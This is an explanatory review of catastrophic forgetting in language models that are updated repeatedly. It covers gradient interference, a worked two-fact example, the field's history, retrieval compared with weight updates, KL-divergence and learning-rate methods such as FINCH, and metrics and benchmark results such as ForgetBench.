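# Catastrophic forgetting in incrementally updated language models and the effect of update intervals

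## What it means to store knowledge in a model's weights and update it

Catastrophic forgetting is the large loss of earlier knowledge or ability that can occur when a neural network trains on new material. Researchers have known of the problem since the 1980s. It matters for language models because they store much of their factual knowledge in their weights, the numbers that any further training changes. After a developer trains a finished model on last month's news, the model may no longer be able to answer some questions it could answer before. How much it loses may depend on how often the developer trains it and how much new material each round includes.

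A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Its weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, that turn the input into those probabilities. A model holds the fact that Paris is the capital of France only in the sense that its weights together give "Paris" a high probability after a question about the French capital. Knowledge held this way, rather than as a list of facts, is called parametric memory.

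### How training writes a fact

An invented fact makes the process easy to follow because no model can have been trained on it before. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote such facts into Qwen3, a family of open models. One was "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C."

An untrained reader of that sentence would expect "heated" after "melts when", and so, presumably, would the model. Suppose it gives "cooled" a probability of 0.02. The loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. If the probability were 0.9, the loss would be about 0.1. Training software averages this loss over the tokens of the example and then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves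 every weight a little in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. O'Neill and colleagues used 0.00003 when they trained all the weights, along with an optimiser, a routine that rescales the gradient for each weight. After enough steps, "cooled" becomes the likely continuation. Fine-tuning applies this procedure to a finished model, using a fairly small, chosen set of examples. The loss covers only the new examples, so no term in the calculation preserves what the model has learned about Paris.

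Reciting the sentence is a weak test of whether the model knows the fact. O'Neill and colleagues also asked questions that were not in the training data, such as how to make solid Zorvathine liquid, or whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The original model got 4% of these questions right. With the relevant fact in its prompt, it got 91% right under a lenient marking scheme that accepted any answer containing the fact. A method of writing facts into weights can therefore be judged by how far it raises the score from 4% towards 91%.

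### Ways of changing the weights

Knowledge editing updates selected facts. It computes a change to a few weight matrices that makes the model give the new answers, usually with a constraint meant to preserve its other answers.

Fine-tuning can change every weight, or it can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each chosen matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 addition has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This is consistent with *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), which gives a saving of two to three orders of magnitude. If the developer merges the addition into the weights after training, as O'Neill and colleagues did after every fact, the original weights are frozen only during that round of training.

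Continued pretraining resumes the next-word training that produced the model, using a large body of newer text. The model trains on a whole corpus from a new domain, language or period rather than on selected facts. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) reports that continued pretraining on raw documents alone often produces shallow memorisation that does not support recall or reasoning.

### A stream of updates

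Any of these methods can be used once or many times. An update round is one complete change to the weights using one set of new material, after which people use the model or update it again. Group size is the number of new facts or documents the model trains on together in one round. The update interval is the time, or the amount of new material, between rounds. The memory age of a fact is the number of updates since the model learned it.

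Imagine that one new fact arrives each day for twelve days, with Zorvathine first. Four schedules for the same stream look like this:

| Schedule | Update rounds | Group size | Update interval | Memory age of the Zorvathine fact at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train every day | 12 | 1 | 1 day | 11 |
| Train every fourth day, four facts together | 3 | 4 | 4 days | 2 |
| Save four facts, then train them one after another | 12 | 1 | none within a burst, 4 days between bursts | 11 |
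| Train once, on day 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 days | 0 |

Waiting also has a drawback, since under the last schedule the model cannot answer a question about Zorvathine for eleven days. Results on update schedules are easy to misread. In the table, going from daily training to a single round on day 12 changes the interval, the group size and the memory age together, so a difference in forgetting could come from any of them. The third schedule separates the effect of waiting from the effect of grouping. O'Neill and colleagues ran the equivalent of the first schedule, with twenty facts in twenty rounds.

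Repeated updates can make a model forget two kinds of things. It can forget the content of earlier updates; by day 12, it may have lost Zorvathine. It can also forget what it learned in its original training, including facts such as the capital of France and abilities such as reasoning or following instructions. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the field's usual aim as keeping down the sum of the expected losses on all tasks so far, when the data for the earlier tasks are unavailable or restricted. If the original training counts as the first task, the sum includes both kinds of forgetting, but it can hide a large change in one of them.

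The evidence that later training damages a model's original abilities is fairly broad. Hou and colleagues survey work in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning proceeded. Among models with one to seven billion weights, the larger ones declined more. Other work in the survey found that instruction following and safety training also eroded. However, one study they cite found that part of the measured decline was a recoverable failure to apply knowledge to the task, when the model still had that knowledge.

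A model can retain most of the facts added in earlier updates while getting worse at other tasks, so testing only the added facts can miss most of the damage. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) added six sets of new material, one after another, to a compressed model with eight billion weights. They kept each change within the rounding error left by compression and mixed in earlier material as they went. At the end, recall of every earlier set was still at least 92.8% of its initial level. Over the same cycle, the model's score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a passage, fell by 13.7 points, including 8.2 points from the first set alone.

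### Where the problem came from

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, in a network that was tiny by present standards. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), the network first learned the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right. It then trained on the 17 sums that involve a two. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

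Some interference was to be expected, and people show it too. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually and could still recall more than half of it once they had mastered the second. When McCloskey and Cohen gave their network a comparable task, it lost almost all of the first list before it got any answer from the second right.

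*Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) found the same rapid loss. Several changes to the networks, including giving them prior knowledge, did not eliminate it. The simulations also bear directly on update schedules, because in the larger networks, items trained in groups survived later learning better than items trained one at a time, although the losses were still large.

French traces catastrophic forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalise. A lookup table keeps its old entries intact but cannot generalise. Catastrophic forgetting is an extreme case of an older problem, the trade-off between stability (keeping old knowledge) and plasticity (taking in new knowledge). Language models can lose old knowledge or fail to take in new knowledge. In one run of the six-part sequence by Liu and colleagues, the model kept its old material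 but became worse at learning. Its recall of each set just after training fell from 0.76 for the first set to 0.38 for the last.

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) gave an influential answer in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. They took a small network that had learned facts about plants and animals and taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When they trained it repeatedly on only the penguin facts, it learned them quickly but began to attribute the penguin's abilities to other animals. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the rest of the material, the network took much longer to learn them, but this hardly disturbed what it already knew.

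From this they argued that a network can safely add to a structured body of knowledge if it learns slowly and interleaves new items with old ones. They proposed that the brain learns quickly through a separate system, the hippocampus, which records new experiences at once and reinstates them over time. Each reinstatement changes the neocortex a little. This would explain why damage to the hippocampus disrupts recent memories but spares older ones. Replay applies the same idea to machines by mixing old training material into new training.

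The need for slow learning is less general than the 1995 paper suggested. McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020) showed in *Integration of new information in memory* that a network can quickly learn the parts of a new item that fit its existing knowledge, without interleaving. Only the parts that need a new distinction must be learned slowly, and interleaving them with similar items can be enough. A typical new fish is therefore much easier to learn than the penguin. If this carries over to language models, experiments with facts like Zorvathine, most of which contradict what the model already holds, probably show more damage than training on ordinary news would cause.

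### Why update weights at all

Developers can give a model new facts without changing its weights. They can put the facts in the prompt, where they last only as long as the prompt does. They can also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a store of documents for passages relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt. RAG resembles the fast half of the 1995 scheme, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* describes it as the default when a company's model must answer questions about documents it wasn't trained on.

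There are strong reasons to keep new facts outside the weights. An operator can correct or delete an entry in an external store and see where an answer came from. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate parametric memory as the weakest for auditing and deletion among the kinds of memory they compare. Any change to the weights also produces a different model, and Liu and colleagues point out that test reports and certifications refer to the old one.

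Models also tend to use a fact better when it is in the prompt than when it is only in their weights. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) found that recall of the same 100 facts was 0.80 with the facts in the prompt and 0.30 from the weights. This gap may not hold generally, since Liu and colleagues got 83–99% of a corpus of real facts into various models. Using trained facts flexibly is harder than recalling them. For example, a model trained on "B's mother is A" can fail to say who A's son is. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that facts in the prompt often support such inferences better than fine-tuning does, though adding reworded and derived statements to the training data can close the gap.

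However, retrieval adds search time and extra text to every question, and lookups can fail. Han, He and colleagues (2026) note in *From Lookups to Lessons* that a longer context window does not guarantee that a model uses what is in it. Storage is a weaker objection than it may seem, because a plain-text store is far smaller than one that keeps a vector for every token. The pipeline that Han, He and colleagues measured kept a vector for every token and retained 602 GiB for about one sixty-fourth of English Wikipedia.

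The lookup failures seem more serious. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model will repeat it. A system that searches only when the model signals a need may also fail to search when it should. *From Memorization to Absorption* notes that models often don't recognise the need when their partial knowledge is enough to produce a confident wrong answer.

Storing knowledge in the weights can also improve accuracy when a model uses retrieval. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes continued pretraining of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on synthetic text derived from a small collection of documents. Without access to the documents, the model's accuracy on questions about them rose from 39.49% to 56.22%. This was more than 80% of the gain from retrieval, in a setting where the search almost always found the right passage. Combining the further-trained model with retrieval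 worked better than using retrieval with the original model.

The choice is partly about which knowledge to store in the weights. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) proposes keeping stable, widely used knowledge in trained modules and sending individual factual updates to an explicit store, because revising anything in the trained part means retraining or rebuilding it. Prices that change weekly and personal details that someone may ask to have deleted are poorly suited to the weights under almost any update schedule. The weights are better suited to bodies of knowledge that many questions draw on and that grow faster than they are corrected, such as the literature of a technical field.

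## Why a new update overwrites earlier knowledge

One set of weights produces all of a model's answers, so a gradient step computed on new material also changes what the model outputs about everything else. For a small step, a short calculation gives the size and sign of this side effect. Call the new material B and the old material A. A step on B with learning rate η changes the weights by −η times the gradient of B's loss. Multiplying each weight's change by the matching entry in the gradient of A's loss, and adding up the results, gives

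change in loss on A ≈ −η × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is the sum of the two gradients' weight-by-weight products. With B in place of A, the result is −η times the squared length of B's own gradient. This is never positive, so a small enough step does not harm performance on the material it trains on.

If the inner product is negative, the step raises the loss on A and moves the model towards forgetting it. If it is positive, training on B lowers the loss on A, as might happen when a news report restates an older fact. If it is zero, the loss on A stays the same to first order, either because A and B depend on different weights or because changes to some weights raise the loss as much as changes to others lower it.

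In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured these products in five models with one to seven billion weights. They trained each model on the benchmark questions it had got wrong, then checked which of its right answers it lost. Roughly half to three-quarters of the weights contributed negative products, and the total was negative in every case. They then ranked the old questions with negative products by size. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the largest model lost 36.0% of its right answers in the third with the most negative products and 0.9% in the third with the least negative. The difference nearly vanished in one case, a three-billion-weight Llama model on medical questions (12.6% against 11.1%). The difference may also overstate the role of conflict, because a question the model only just gets right tends to have a large gradient, and therefore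 a large product, and its answer is easy to lose anyway.

Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to prevent this, because its loss covers only the new examples. A step against A's gradient would repair the damage, but the training software never computes that gradient. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves an extreme case. The model in the proof outputs a mixture of an old distribution and a new one, in adjustable proportions, and trains only on samples from the new one. Its loss rises strictly with the share of the old distribution, so training drives that share to zero, even though the model could represent both. The old and new material in this proof compete for the same probability. Questions about Paris and Zorvathine, however, have separate answers, so a language model can in principle learn one without losing the other, although the loss does not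 reward it for keeping the old answer.

Developers therefore have to add protection for earlier knowledge themselves. In *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2025) record how much each weight contributes to lowering the loss on general text, then add a penalty during fine-tuning for moving the weights that contributed most. Replay is more direct because it puts A's own gradient back into the step.

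### Two facts in one row of weights

A model with two weights is small enough to work through by hand. Its weights form a row, W, that starts at (0, 0). Each fact has a key, which stands for the model's internal state when it processes the question, and a target, which is the number the model should return. The model returns the inner product of W and the key, called its reading. Fact one has the key (1, 0) and the target 1. Fact two has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the target −1.

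To write a fact, add this to W:

r kᵀ(kkᵀ + 0.1I)⁻¹

k is the key as a column, r is the current error (target minus reading) and I is the identity matrix. The formula gives the change that minimises the squared error on the fact plus 0.1 times the squared length of the change. Because both keys have length 1, the formula simplifies to r kᵀ/1.1, which equals one gradient step on half the squared error with a learning rate of 1/1.1.

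| Stage | W | Fact one (target 1) | Fact two (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After writing fact one | (0.909, 0) | 0.909 | 0.545 |
| After writing fact two | (0.066, −1.124) | 0.066 | −0.860 |

The first write raises the output for fact one to 0.909, slightly below 1 because of the penalty. It also moves the output for fact two to 0.545, away from its target of −1. The second write therefore has to correct an error of −1.545 instead of −1, and it adds −1.405 × (0.6, 0.8) to the row. This lowers the first weight, the only one fact one depends on, by 0.843 to 0.066. The model has learned fact two fairly well and has almost completely lost fact one.

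The loss of 0.843 is 1.405 times 0.6, and 0.6 is the inner product of the two keys, or their overlap. Changing the overlap while keeping both keys at length 1 gives the following readings:

| Overlap of the keys | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact one after the second write | 0.909 | 0.810 | 0.562 | 0.066 | −0.579 |

The damage grows faster than the overlap because a larger overlap also increases the error the second write has to correct. The direction of the change depends on the targets. If fact two had a target of 1, the second write would raise fact one to 1.157.

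The weights can store both facts, since the values (1, −2) would return both targets exactly. Solving for both facts at once comes much closer to the targets than writing one fact after the other. The second write misses the joint solution because its formula contains only fact two's key and error.

Keys in a real model have thousands of entries, and two random vectors of that length are usually close to perpendicular. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) analyses the case of many facts, where interference with an old fact is a sum of terms, each depending on how much a new fact's key and answer overlap with the old ones. The model forgets the old fact when the sum exceeds that fact's margin, which is the right answer's lead over its closest rival. The random part of the interference shrinks as the vectors get longer, so systematic overlaps, such as those between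 facts of the same form, probably matter most. The training text also matters, because varied examples of a fact give a different gradient from one repeated sentence.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that early in fine-tuning on new facts, all the internal states shift in one common direction. The model rescales each state to a fixed length, so as the common part grows, the part that distinguishes one fact from another shrinks, and the old facts become harder to tell apart. The shift eventually interferes with the new facts too. Once the model begins to learn those individually, training reverses the shift and the model recovers old facts. Recovery is possible partly because the weights that turn internal states into the old answers have barely changed. Testing old facts partway through training can therefore overstate how much the model has permanently forgotten.

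### Where the first-order formula fails

The formula underestimates how much the second write raises fact one's loss in the two-fact example. After the first write, the error on fact one is only 0.091, so its gradient is small. The formula predicts that the loss, measured as half the squared error, will rise by 0.077, but it actually rises by 0.432. The difference comes from curvature. The second write starts near the minimum of fact one's loss, where the slope is slight, and moves the row far enough that the slope becomes much steeper.

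The same thing should happen with any old material that the model has learned well. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, approximate forgetting in this case as

½ × alignment × (distance moved)² × average curvature

Alignment is the damage the update does relative to a random move of the same length. A random move would do very little damage, since few directions in a trained network have high curvature. But in the experiments, nearly 10% of the update lay along the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature, which multiplied forgetting by about a thousand. The first-order formula captured little of the damage and sometimes predicted an improvement.

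The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similar data cannot fully explain it. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the weights. Training on the old task leaves weight matrices that carry signals mainly along a few directions. The new gradients and the old task's sensitive directions both pass through those matrices, which confines them to the same small part of the weight space. Peng and colleagues derive this for simplified linear networks and test it mostly on standard image datasets, so the factor of a thousand may not apply to large language models. Their result is compatible with the one from Yang and colleagues, because an inner product can rank questions correctly by risk and still greatly misestimate the size of the loss.

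In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested how far local measurements can be trusted in language models. They tracked the margins of 64 protected facts during short LoRA runs on models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. At points along a run, they changed the weights slightly, replayed the remaining steps, and recorded how each margin responded. These responses predicted the effects of other small changes almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five forecasts of forgetting based on the same measurements failed. In the smallest model, losing a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any they had validated.

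Su and Zhang had more success identifying facts that were safe. For each fact, they compared its distance from the point of being forgotten with a measure of how much its response to nudges changed during the run. The distance was larger for 31% of the facts they considered, and the model never forgot any of these in 44,976 checks. Su and Zhang noticed this pattern after seeing some of the data, though a stricter version held in later confirmatory tests. The result may not carry over to ordinary practice, because their runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps and used plain gradient descent. With Adam, a much more common optimiser, the responses stopped scaling with the size of the nudge after about ten steps.

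### How far the outputs move

The distance the weights move is a poor guide to forgetting by itself. In the two-fact example the second write moved the row by 1.405, but a move of the same length along (0, 1) would have left fact one untouched. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure the change in the model's outputs instead. For each prompt from the new task, they compare the original probabilities p with the fine-tuned probabilities q using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

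KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

The divergence, averaged over prompts, is zero if training leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but it can be large even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model divides its probability equally between two acceptable answers, and training changes the split to 0.9 and 0.1. Its accuracy is unchanged, but the divergence is 0.51.

Shenfeld and colleagues began by comparing two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They used each method to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open three-billion-weight model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and repeated the training under dozens of settings. They used six unrelated benchmarks to measure what the model lost. At the same accuracy on the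 new task, RL preserved much more of the model's earlier ability. In mathematics, supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced earlier ability even when it improved the new task only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in larger versions of the model, with 7 and 14 billion weights.

To find out why, they built a small network that they could train about 500 times per method. It first learned to classify images of digits and clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could reach perfect accuracy with many different output distributions. When they plotted forgetting of the clothing against KL divergence, the runs from all the training methods fell on one curve. Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well:

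| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

In the language models, KL divergence explained 0.71 of the variation.

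A further experiment gives some evidence that the link is causal, at least in the small network. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original outputs, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did under RL. So RL's advantage appears to come from staying close to the original outputs, which it does because it reweights answers the model already gives.

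In the small network, training steps that shifted the digit outputs more, as measured by KL divergence, also tended to point more closely in the direction that raised the loss on clothing. This links KL divergence to the gradient calculation, but Shenfeld and colleagues say they still cannot explain the mechanism.

This remedy is hard to apply to new facts. RL can only reinforce answers that a model sometimes produces, and a model will rarely guess an unfamiliar name or date. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) points out that raw documents also provide no reward signal. Some movement is also unavoidable with any training method. In the Zorvathine example, raising the probability of "cooled" from 0.02 to 0.9 requires a KL divergence of at least 2.16 on that token. A developer can only try to avoid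 moving the model further than is necessary to teach the new fact.

### Smaller steps when the loss is high

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, limit the movement by adjusting the learning rate during training. Their method, FINCH, starts from the same inner product. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two gradients' lengths. If A's gradient stays below some fixed length, the harm from one step is at most a constant times η times the length of B's gradient. They show that this length is in turn at most a constant times the square root of the loss on B. Apart from a smaller second-order term, this gives

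increase in loss on A ≤ constant × η × √(loss on B)

With a fixed learning rate, the limit is loosest at the start of training, when the new material is least familiar. FINCH sets the learning rate η in proportion to 1/√loss, so the limit stays the same throughout. The loss on "cooled" before training is 3.9, which gives a learning rate about six times smaller than a loss of 0.1 would. In practice, the method uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate.

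Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B. The models learned facts about 200 fictional authors, chemistry questions, and instruction following in Galician. Four general benchmarks measured forgetting. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the author facts:

| Training method | Accuracy on the new facts | Average change on the old benchmarks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 |
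| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Fixed small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| Gradients clipped to length 0.01 | 81.8% | −8.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 |

Across the six combinations of model and task, the average declines added up to 61.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 with FINCH, which gives the paper's headline figure of a 93% reduction in forgetting. The total for FINCH subtracts small gains in two of the six settings. Counting only the declines, the reduction is about 91%. Averages over benchmarks can also hide losses, since new training can improve some old abilities while it damages others. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, criticise standard measures of forgetting for mixing these gains and losses. FINCH was less effective at preserving calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Calibration error rose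 by 9.1 points with FINCH and 14.7 with ordinary fine-tuning.

The evidence for FINCH's results is stronger than the evidence for their explanation. If the length of B's gradient drives forgetting, clipping the gradient should reduce it, but clipping barely helped. This is probably because the experiments used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size and so undoes much of the clipping. The proof covers only plain gradient descent. FINCH may work simply because it takes small steps early on, when the material is unfamiliar.

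Prashant and colleagues also tested only one round of training and measured only the model's original abilities, so it is unknown whether FINCH would protect facts added in earlier rounds. Each round on unfamiliar material begins with a high loss, so training on one fact a day for twelve days would go through this risky phase twelve times. FINCH could matter more on such a schedule than in a single round.

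### What distance leaves out

Later work supports measuring how much an update changes a model's outputs rather than its weights. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compares two optimisers that change the weights in very different ways. Neither caused systematically more forgetting than the other, and KL divergence was more informative about forgetting than the learning rate or the size of the weight change.

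KL divergence and forgetting are less closely related than the results from the small network suggested. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the drop on other tasks, with some larger shifts causing less forgetting. Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the most relevant test for knowledge updates, training two models on new documents with several methods. On invented news stories, KL divergence correlated positively with losses in instruction following and mathematics, at 0.22 to 0.54. On biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation is based on only a few training methods, so the negative ones may be noise, but the results give little support for using KL divergence to predict the damage from a knowledge update.

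Shenfeld and colleagues measure the divergence on prompts from the new task, but a model can change little on those prompts while changing a lot on others. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that limiting the divergence on new inputs protects an old task only if the old and new inputs are similar. KL divergence measured on the old task's own inputs does give a guaranteed limit on the loss of performance. Developers can measure it for facts added in a previous round if they have kept those facts, but measuring it for everything a model learned in its original training is much harder.

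A developer also cannot predict from a single distance which abilities will suffer. When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the invented news, the model's mathematics score fell from 49.9% to 24.5% and its instruction-following score from 80.7% to 65.8%, while its score on a general reasoning benchmark fell by only 1.4 points. The abilities that declined most were generally the ones that had gained most from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three of the four models and 0.56 in the fourth. Fine-tuning on documents seemed to move the models partway back to their state before post-training. LoRA usually reduced these losses by moving the models a shorter distance, but the models often learned less as well.

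A model's outputs can also change well before it loses the knowledge behind them. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes small models that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that no longer used some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing patterns, but the internal features that supported those patterns deteriorated only after much longer training. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) argues that output divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting. In a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, supervised fine-tuning disrupted more of the internal circuits behind earlier abilities than reinforcement learning did. Two updates could therefore change a model's outputs by the same amount but leave it with different amounts of recoverable knowledge.

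Finally, some models may have too little room for new material. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that limited capacity sets a minimum level of forgetting. A small model trained on a very large dataset may be nearly full, and may then be unable to learn new information without overwriting some of the old. The two-weight row reaches this limit with a third fact. It can match two targets exactly if their keys point in different directions, but in general it cannot match three, however carefully each is written.

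## How forgetting over time is measured

Most measures of forgetting start from a table of test scores. After each update round i, researchers test the model on every group of material it has trained on so far and record its accuracy on group j as R[i,j]. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined the standard summary scores for such a table. Suppose a model learns three groups of facts in three rounds:

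| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.90 | | |
| After round 2 | 0.60 | 0.88 | |
| After round 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Each column follows one group as it ages, starting with the score just after training. Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

(0.45 + 0.70 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.69

Backward transfer is the average change since each group was new. It leaves out the last group, which no later round could have affected:

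[(0.45 − 0.90) + (0.70 − 0.88)] / 2 = −0.315

A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means that later training improved the model's answers about earlier material.

A model that scored 0.69 on every group in every round would have the same final average with no forgetting. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) warns that the average can also hide uneven results. In the example, the averaged scores range from 0.45 to 0.92.

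Backward transfer can make a model that learns little look stable, because it has little to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on twenty sets of rotated digits in turn. Backward transfer was −0.08 with one pass over each set and −0.40 with five. Final average accuracy was 0.53 with one pass and 0.43 with five. Based on these scores, the network's average accuracy on each set just after training on it was about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five. The one-pass network therefore forgot less partly because it had learned less, although it still finished with higher average accuracy.

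In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) use "intransigence" to mean a failure to learn new material. To measure it, they train a reference model on all the material so far at once, then subtract the updated model's score on the newest group from the reference model's. If the reference model scored 0.95 on group 3 in the example, intransigence would be 0.03.

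Another way to measure forgetting is to compare a group's final score with its best earlier score. If accuracy on a task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then 0.6 and finally 0.5, backward transfer shows a loss of 0.2 from the first score, but the loss from the peak is 0.3. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses a similar measure for streams of 100 tasks. However, the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. A group tested after each of twelve rounds has more chances of a lucky score than one tested after each of three, so this measure can overstate forgetting for the schedule with more tests.

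### Age and the timing of tests

These averages also mix material of different ages. By the end of the example, group 1 has been through two later rounds and group 2 through only one. Dong, Wang and colleagues (*Is One Score Enough?*, 2026) average only material that has been through the same number of later updates. They designed the measure for systems that update an external text memory without changing the model's weights, but the same calculation works here. One round after learning, the average change is (−0.30 − 0.18) / 2 = −0.24. Two rounds after learning, it is −0.45, from group 1 alone.

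Researchers can also test more often than once per round. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested networks after every training step and found that they forgot a substantial amount when they switched to a new task, then recovered. This temporary forgetting happened even with replay, and tests at the end of each task had missed it.

The evaluation interval is the time or number of updates between tests, and it can differ from the update interval. If people use a model only between update rounds, a temporary drop in performance that ends within a round does not harm them. Testing only once every several rounds is a more serious problem, because people may be using the model during a drop that begins and ends between tests.

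### ForgetBench

In *ForgetBench*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) track individual facts through a long series of knowledge edits. They write 500 facts into a model one at a time and, after every ten edits, test it on all the facts written so far. Because each edit is applied separately, the results cannot show whether the model would retain more if the edits were applied in groups of ten.

The benchmark has 6,431 questions of two types. Concept questions ask for one attribute of an invented person, such as "How old is Benjamin White?", where the edit changes the answer from 50 to 37. These facts are independent of each other. Scenario questions come from a simulated social network, where 20 agents run by a language model interacted for more than 50 rounds and produced a graph of 56,095 people, posts and other items. Another model wrote multiple-choice questions about small parts of this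 graph. Some questions combine two relations, such as which user followed one account and also shared a post on a given subject.

Gu and colleagues tested each of four editors on Llama-3 8B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 7B and DeepSeek-R1 7B. MEMIT computes a change to a few weight matrices, AlphaEdit restricts such changes to directions meant to spare existing knowledge, WISE routes edits to added weights, and UltraEdit needs no extra training. The researchers stopped at 500 edits because most editor-model combinations had degraded badly by then.

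The scores they report have these definitions, where Δ is a fact's memory age, counted in edits:

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Edit success | Share of the 50 tests in which the model gets the newest fact right |
| Retention | Accuracy on all earlier facts at each test, averaged over the tests |
| Forgetting curve, F(Δ) | Average accuracy on facts of age Δ |
| Half-life | Smallest Δ at which F(Δ) is at most half of F(0) |
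| Area under the curve | Mean of F(Δ) over all ages |
| Decay | Mean of F(Δ) − F(Δ + 1) |
| Temporal consistency | Of the answers that are right at one test, the share still right at the next |
| Generalisation | Accuracy on reworded questions minus accuracy on the original questions |
| Fluency | Share of the words in the model's responses that appear in an English word list |

The half-life is found by averaging the curve over blocks of ten ages to smooth it, then interpolating between points. The fluency word list also includes numbers and the letters of the answer options.

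The concept questions gave these results for Qwen-2.5, with AlphaEdit on DeepSeek-R1 for comparison:

| Model and editor | Edit success | Retention | Half-life | Area | Consistency | Generalisation | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, MEMIT | 0.20 | 0.059 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.986 | −0.042 | 0.054 |
| Qwen-2.5, WISE | 0.10 | 0.037 | 25 | 0.036 | 0.908 | −0.003 | 0.700 |
| Qwen-2.5, UltraEdit | 0.12 | 0.044 | 12 | 0.036 | 0.917 | −0.019 | 0.726 |
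| Qwen-2.5, AlphaEdit | 0.92 | 0.885 | 452 | 0.804 | 0.792 | −0.559 | 0.885 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AlphaEdit | 1.00 | 0.979 | over 500 | 0.974 | 0.962 | −0.930 | 0.618 |

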